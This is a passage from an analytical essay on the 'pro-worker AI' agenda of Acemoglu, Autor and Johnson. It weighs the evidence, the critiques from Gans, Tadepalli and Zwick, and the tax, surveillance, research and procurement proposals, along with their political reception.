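In the memo's best evidence, ChatGPT helped the weakest writers most, and the customer-support tool helped beginners most. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency among programmers, though it fell just short of statistical significance. In 2023 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson welcomed such results because they wanted AI to raise pay "by leveling workers up". Under their 2026 classification, the results are mainly evidence of expertise-levelling, which may or may not help workers overall. None of the three experiments involved a task that had not existed before.

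The memo's plan for health care has the same difficulty, since nurses would take on doctors' tasks. This shift could still reduce inequality, one of the memo's aims. Nurses would gain, and doctors might move on to more complex cases. If the doctors didn't, their losses could exceed the nurses' gains.

The one "unambiguously pro-worker" category, new tasks, is good for workers partly because its definition leaves out the bad ones. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this work was arguably new, but call it closer to "more work" than to "new work" because it required little scarce expertise and paid poorly.

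### Can expertise be both widespread and scarce?

The economist Joshua Gans has twice criticised the three authors' views. Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a response to their book *Power and Progress*, rejects two of the book's assumptions: that AI will raise productivity only modestly, and that companies adopting it will take a short-sighted view of what workers contribute. Gans argues that companies must reorganise to use AI well, so they do it only when the benefits are large. One of Gans's examples is Copilot, the tool that the memo cites as a success for workers.

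Evidence from programming has since given Gans's view a good deal of support. The gains on individual tasks were large, and the company that doubled its output needed ten months of practice to do it. The 30% rise in software releases is less impressive, and large productivity gains don't show who will receive them.

A later criticism, from Gans, is more damaging. He argues that the 2026 definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox, because it requires technology both to expand workers' capabilities and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and it becomes less scarce as a tool makes more people capable. Gans compares this with schooling. People who could read did very well when few others could, and universal education ended that advantage, but nobody concludes that education is bad for workers.

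Both requirements can be met if demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it. Liftoff would have this effect for the first mechanics who moved to spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that those mechanics might later object to a Liftoff II that trained their competitors even faster. This worries them less, they write, because most people dislike competition in practice. Their view is reasonable, but it supports Gans, because the same kind of tool creates new opportunities for the first group and levels the expertise of the next.

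The comparison with schooling also suggests that the definition measures the wrong thing. A tool that made everyone a competent electrician would lower the value of electricians' expertise, but most workers might be better off because they could fix their own wiring.

### How much more will people buy?

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect on workers depends on demand in the economy, not on the tool. Suppose a town's electricians work 200 hours a week doing 100 two-hour repairs. AI then halves the time per repair, and prices fall. The electricians' work drops to 150 hours if customers now want 150 repairs a week, but rises to 250 hours if they want 250.

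One of Tadepalli's real examples is fertiliser. It automates no farm work, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, but they also made branches more worthwhile, which helped teller employment. Tellers lost jobs later, when the iPhone let customers bank without visiting a branch. Tadepalli says the iPhone meets the definition of pro-worker technology, but that is doubtful, since mobile banking also let software do things tellers used to do.

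Acemoglu and colleagues already accept much of this. In their table, they rate labour-augmenting technology as ambiguous because higher output can lower prices. They are also tentative about a search tool that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. They consider it pro-worker if examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, but it may just save labour if it only speeds up the work examiners already do. Tadepalli fairly complains that they ignore these qualifications in their enthusiasm for pro-worker AI.

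But Tadepalli goes too far in concluding that pro-worker AI doesn't exist. A tool's design affects how many people can do a job, so at any given level of demand for aircraft repairs, mechanics would earn more with the Assistant than with the Automator, which lets untrained people compete for their jobs.

Employers can also change how they use a tool. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that advises cleaners and checks their finished work, and they compare it with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They consider only the assistant potentially pro-worker, though they guess that both use much the same technology. They say they don't know whether employers will find it more profitable to use the assistant to monitor cleaners.

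## The five policy recommendations and how they were received

Profitability partly determines whether employers use AI to equip workers or to monitor them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want the federal government to change those incentives. Their tax proposal has the most research behind it and has drawn the most detailed criticism.

### Equal taxes on workers and software

The memo recommends the same marginal tax rate on hiring or training a worker as on buying equipment or software. Companies would then automate only where a machine was cheaper without a tax advantage, and would have more reason to invest in people.

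Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The lower figure combines payroll tax, income tax and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than their cost. The higher figure also counts the public support that people lose when they take a job. For software and equipment, the rate fell from about 10% in the 2010s to 5% after a 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost at once.

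These rates are easy to misread because they apply to different things. The labour tax applies to everything an employer pays a worker. The software tax applies only to the investors' return, after subtracting the value that the software loses as it ages. Suppose a worker receives $50,000 a year in pay and benefits after tax. A company also buys $100,000 of software, which loses 23.4% of its value in a year, and its investors expect to earn 4.4% after tax. (Both percentages are close to the ones in the paper.)

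| Tax rate | Yearly cost of the worker | Yearly cost of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $52,632 | $28,032 |
| 25.5% | $67,114 | $29,306 |

At the paper's rates, the worker is in the bottom row and the software in the top one. Raising the software tax to match the labour tax would make the software only 4.5% more expensive to use, while cutting the labour tax to match the software tax would make the worker 22% cheaper to employ, if her take-home pay stayed the same. Most of the effect on hiring would therefore have to come from lower taxes on work, which would cost the government a lot of revenue. Acemoglu suggested to the Senate forum that Congress could reduce or abolish payroll taxes, limit deductions for investment, or raise corporate taxes. Payroll taxes fund Social Security (the public pension system), and he did not say how much of that money the other two changes would replace.

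The 2020 paper goes further than the memo. In its model, the best tax rate is higher for capital (26.7%) than for labour (18.2%). Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%, but the welfare gain would be worth only 0.38% of consumption.

The three economists also considered a tax on automation alone, in case Congress can't fix the main rates. With an automation tax of 10.15%, a company would automate a task only if the machine cut the cost by more than that. The memo doesn't include this idea, although it would avoid a drawback of a general software tax, which makes the electrician's diagnostic tool more expensive too. But under an automation tax, someone has to decide which software automates work. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, expected companies to hire consultants to get around the tax, as they already do to relabel parts of buildings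 and deduct the cost sooner. Acemoglu agreed that the practical side needed more thought.

Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, also doubted the numbers. A government can tax capital heavily without much harm if people keep saving and investing. The model assumes that the supply of capital responds to tax about as weakly as the supply of labour, with an elasticity of 0.65. Zwick cited estimates of between 6 and 14. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Robert Hall said that if the response were unlimited, the best capital tax would be around 10%, the rate companies paid in the 2010s according to the paper. Acemoglu replied that the best studies put the elasticity near 0.7, but conceded that the evidence was noisy. Because the elasticity is so uncertain, the model's "best" rates are little more than illustrations.

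Zwick's evidence on how tax breaks have affected jobs is a bigger problem for the memo. Companies that bought more equipment because they could deduct it faster also spent more on wages, and studies of local areas found that employment stayed the same or rose. However, one study found that such companies employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, which fits the memo's concern about inequality better than its concern about jobs. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth.

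### What the 2025 tax law did

Some critics deny that the tax code favours machines. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, points out that companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so an immediate deduction for software treats the two equally. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that such a deduction postpones tax, and blames the 5% estimate largely on a failure to account for this properly. Michel accepts that employers pay payroll tax on people and not on machines, but argues that workers bear nearly all of it through lower pay, so it gives companies no reason to prefer machines.

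The point about deductions is correct. The point about payroll tax is too strong, because if lower take-home pay leads some people to work less, employers have to offer higher pay to fill jobs, which makes machines relatively cheaper. Timing doesn't explain the low rate on software either. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) accounts for timing and still puts the rate on packaged software bought by corporations at 1.8%.

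That rate is the result of the 2025 federal tax law, which made the full immediate deduction permanent. The deduction had started to shrink in 2023 and would have ended in 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, the change reduced the corporate rate on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%, and on equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%. Letting the deduction expire would have narrowed the gap, as the memo recommends, but the law widened it.

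The harm to workers may still be small. The same analysts expect the law to raise investment by only 1.4%, which fits the table above, where tax is a small part of the cost of using software. They also estimate the tax rate on employers' investment in firm-specific skills at 1.8%, so by that measure training already gets the same tax treatment as software.

Democrats in Congress proposed new taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to fund help for workers. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill in August that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reported that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust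 fund for workers and jobseekers. In October, Sen. Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres and an end to some of their tax breaks, according to Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026).

Johnson has some sympathy for this approach. Michel quotes him calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". But such a tax would apply whether a program replaces an electrician or helps her, so it might also slow the kind of AI that supporters of pro-worker AI want more of.

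### Surveillance and worker voice

The second policy would use the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, to limit how employers monitor workers. The memo also recommends restricting the use of poorly tested AI in hiring, firing and monitoring. Surveillance lets a company get more work out of people without training them or paying them better. If surveillance were harder, companies would have more reason to offer better tools and pay.

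In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues supplied some of the evidence the memo lacked. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, has used AI in Colombia to analyse video from workers' homes. The system marks people as idle if they stop using the keyboard or mouse, and sends managers screenshots if they eat at their desks. The three economists also cite research linking surveillance to worse mental health, and undercover reporting on warehouse workers who skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs.

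Skipped bathroom breaks are a health problem, so OSHA is a sensible place to start. But safety rules can't do much about an employer who uses monitoring to keep wages down, because low pay is not a safety hazard, and they can't require anyone to build a better tool.

Federal policy has moved away from such limits. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise, warned employers that intrusive monitoring could break labour law. A successor withdrew the warning in February 2025. Some states have done more. Illinois passed a law in 2024 requiring employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. California's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

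The memo's suggestion about worker voice is too vague to be much of a policy. It says that finding ways to give workers a say "could also be helpful", but doesn't specify whether this means union bargaining, seats on company boards or something else. The 2026 paper mentions unions by name but offers no mechanism either. It also weakens the demand on surveillance, saying that health and safety rules "may need to be updated", where the 2023 memo said they "need to be updated".

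### Research on the DARPA model

The third policy is more public money for research on AI that helps people work. The model is DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose competitions helped produce self-driving cars. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that it is hard to target human-complementary work in the abstract, so they would concentrate on education, health care and training for the skilled trades. Acemoglu told senators that this might need a new agency, perhaps called the "National Institutes of Computing".

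Self-driving cars are a strange model for pro-worker AI, since they replace drivers. The DARPA method is also difficult to copy, because the effect of a technology on workers is harder to judge than whether a car has finished a course. A competition for AI tutors could measure how much pupils learn, but not whether schools will later employ fewer teachers.

Another problem is the scale of public funding. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the federal government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they call "surely enough money to move the needle". One optimistic projection cited by Michel puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion in a single year, nearly 500 times as much. Public money is unlikely to change the direction of the whole industry, but it might still matter in neglected areas, such as how to design AI that improves a nurse's judgement instead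 of making it worse.

The 2026 paper also discusses failure more openly. China supports many competing companies in the industries it wants to develop, and most of those companies fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics could tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

### Government expertise and public purchasing

The fourth and fifth policies are linked because the AI experts who advise federal agencies would also assess products for publicly funded schools and health care. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson insist that these experts must not work for technology companies, even indirectly. They acknowledge that government can't easily compete with those companies on pay, so they propose making the service prestigious. They don't specify its budget, size or legal powers.

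The federal government has a body with some of this expertise, the AI Safety Institute, which was set up in 2023 and which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But it was created to deal with safety, security and standards, not to advise school districts on whether to buy an AI tutor. The Department of Education came closer to that in July 2025, when it told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI and that the tools should support teachers, not replace them. The department gave guidance on how to use AI but did not test any products.

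Public purchasing may be the most powerful of the five ideas. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. They cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

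That example shows that federal money can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can make the technology good for staff. Expert advice on a product's quality has the same limit. The 2026 paper's proposal is better: set Medicare and Medicaid payments for care that nurse practitioners and other non-physicians provide with AI's help. A clinic could collect those payments only if it employed those workers.

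### From five policies to nine

The 2026 paper keeps all five ideas in some form and adds three.

| 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and equipment or software | Kept, but moved from first place to fifth |
| Surveillance limits and worker voice | Kept, with worker voice as the main heading |
| Public research funding | Split into grants and prize competitions |
| Federal centre of AI expertise | Kept, with state governments included |
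| Advice on AI for schools and health care | Folded into wider use of public purchasing |
| – | Antitrust enforcement |
| – | Protection against "expertise theft" |
| – | Looser occupational licensing |

The case for antitrust is that start-ups build what the dominant AI companies want to buy. More competition among developers might bring more variety, but it wouldn't necessarily change what their customers want. Acemoglu (2023) himself told senators in *Written Testimony* that competitive pressure is one reason American companies focus on cutting costs.

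Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use "expertise theft" to mean training AI on people's work without paying them. This includes the work of writers and artists, and of employees whose skilled performance teaches a system to replace them. The authors compare the situation to the music piracy of the Napster era and want laws that give workers more ownership of what they know. Such laws seem fair to the workers, but they would also affect tools that the authors like. Schneider Electric's assistant, for instance, depends on problems that experienced electricians have documented. If the company had to pay for that knowledge, the tool would cost more, though the electricians would share in the gains.

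Looser licensing would let people use the abilities they gain from AI. A nurse practitioner with a good AI tool gains little if the law reserves the task for doctors, and the American Medical Association has opposed wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that generally finds licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. But licences also keep some kinds of expertise scarce. The 2026 recommendations would therefore protect experts from AI trained on their work while exposing them to more competition from people who use AI. Both measures can be justified, but they help different workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't explain how to choose between them.

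### How the ideas travelled

On 8 November 2023, six days after the Senate forum, Acemoglu cited the memo again in testimony to the Senate committee on homeland security. On both occasions he recommended research funding, a more equal tax system and OSHA rules on surveillance, but left out the federal centre of expertise and the advice to schools and hospitals. He also asked for property rights over data, and in the testimony he added antitrust measures and a tax on digital advertising. He had therefore already proposed two of the ideas that were presented as new in 2026.

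Very different politicians and organisations later used similar language. Vice President J. D. Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path" for AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, launched a campaign for worker-centred AI that October. Neither is evidence that the memo persuaded anyone, because "pro-worker" is an attractive label for almost any policy. Vance used it in a speech that also warned against excessive regulation, and the Trump administration later made the tax advantage for software permanent.

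### Can governments steer a technology?

In March 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that officials can't foresee what a technology will do. An official in the 1970s, for example, would probably not have guessed that cash machines would help keep bank tellers employed for years.

This is a serious problem for the grants and the expert advice, which require someone to pick promising tools in advance, but much less of one for equal tax rates, which leave the choice of technology to companies. Acemoglu also argued in his Senate testimony that countries whose institutions encourage pro-worker outcomes get pro-worker technology. If he is right, governments can influence the general direction of technology without predicting the effect of each product. But differences between countries have many causes, and he admitted to the senators that it is "not certain"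 whether computers led to so much automation because of people's choices or because automation was what computers did best.

Tadepalli, who doubts that pro-worker AI exists, regards the tax and bargaining measures as redistribution under another name. That reasonably describes the bargaining measures, which would help workers get a larger share of the profits whatever tools they used, but it fits the tax proposal less well. The 2020 paper aims to raise employment, and its authors say that redistributing income is not the main goal. Acemoglu also told the Senate forum that relying mainly on redistribution could backfire, because a higher minimum wage, for example, might encourage companies to automate more.

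Critics on the left think the programme is too timid. A 2024 paper on *Power and Progress* in the journal *AI & Society* and an August 2026 piece in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* faulted it for being vague or for neglecting worker power and shorter hours. The charge of vagueness is fair, at least for worker voice. The omission of shorter hours also matters, because if AI lets people produce the same amount in less time, a shorter working week is one way for them to benefit without anyone having to invent new tasks. It would not make their expertise more valuable, which is Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's aim, but many workers might prefer it.
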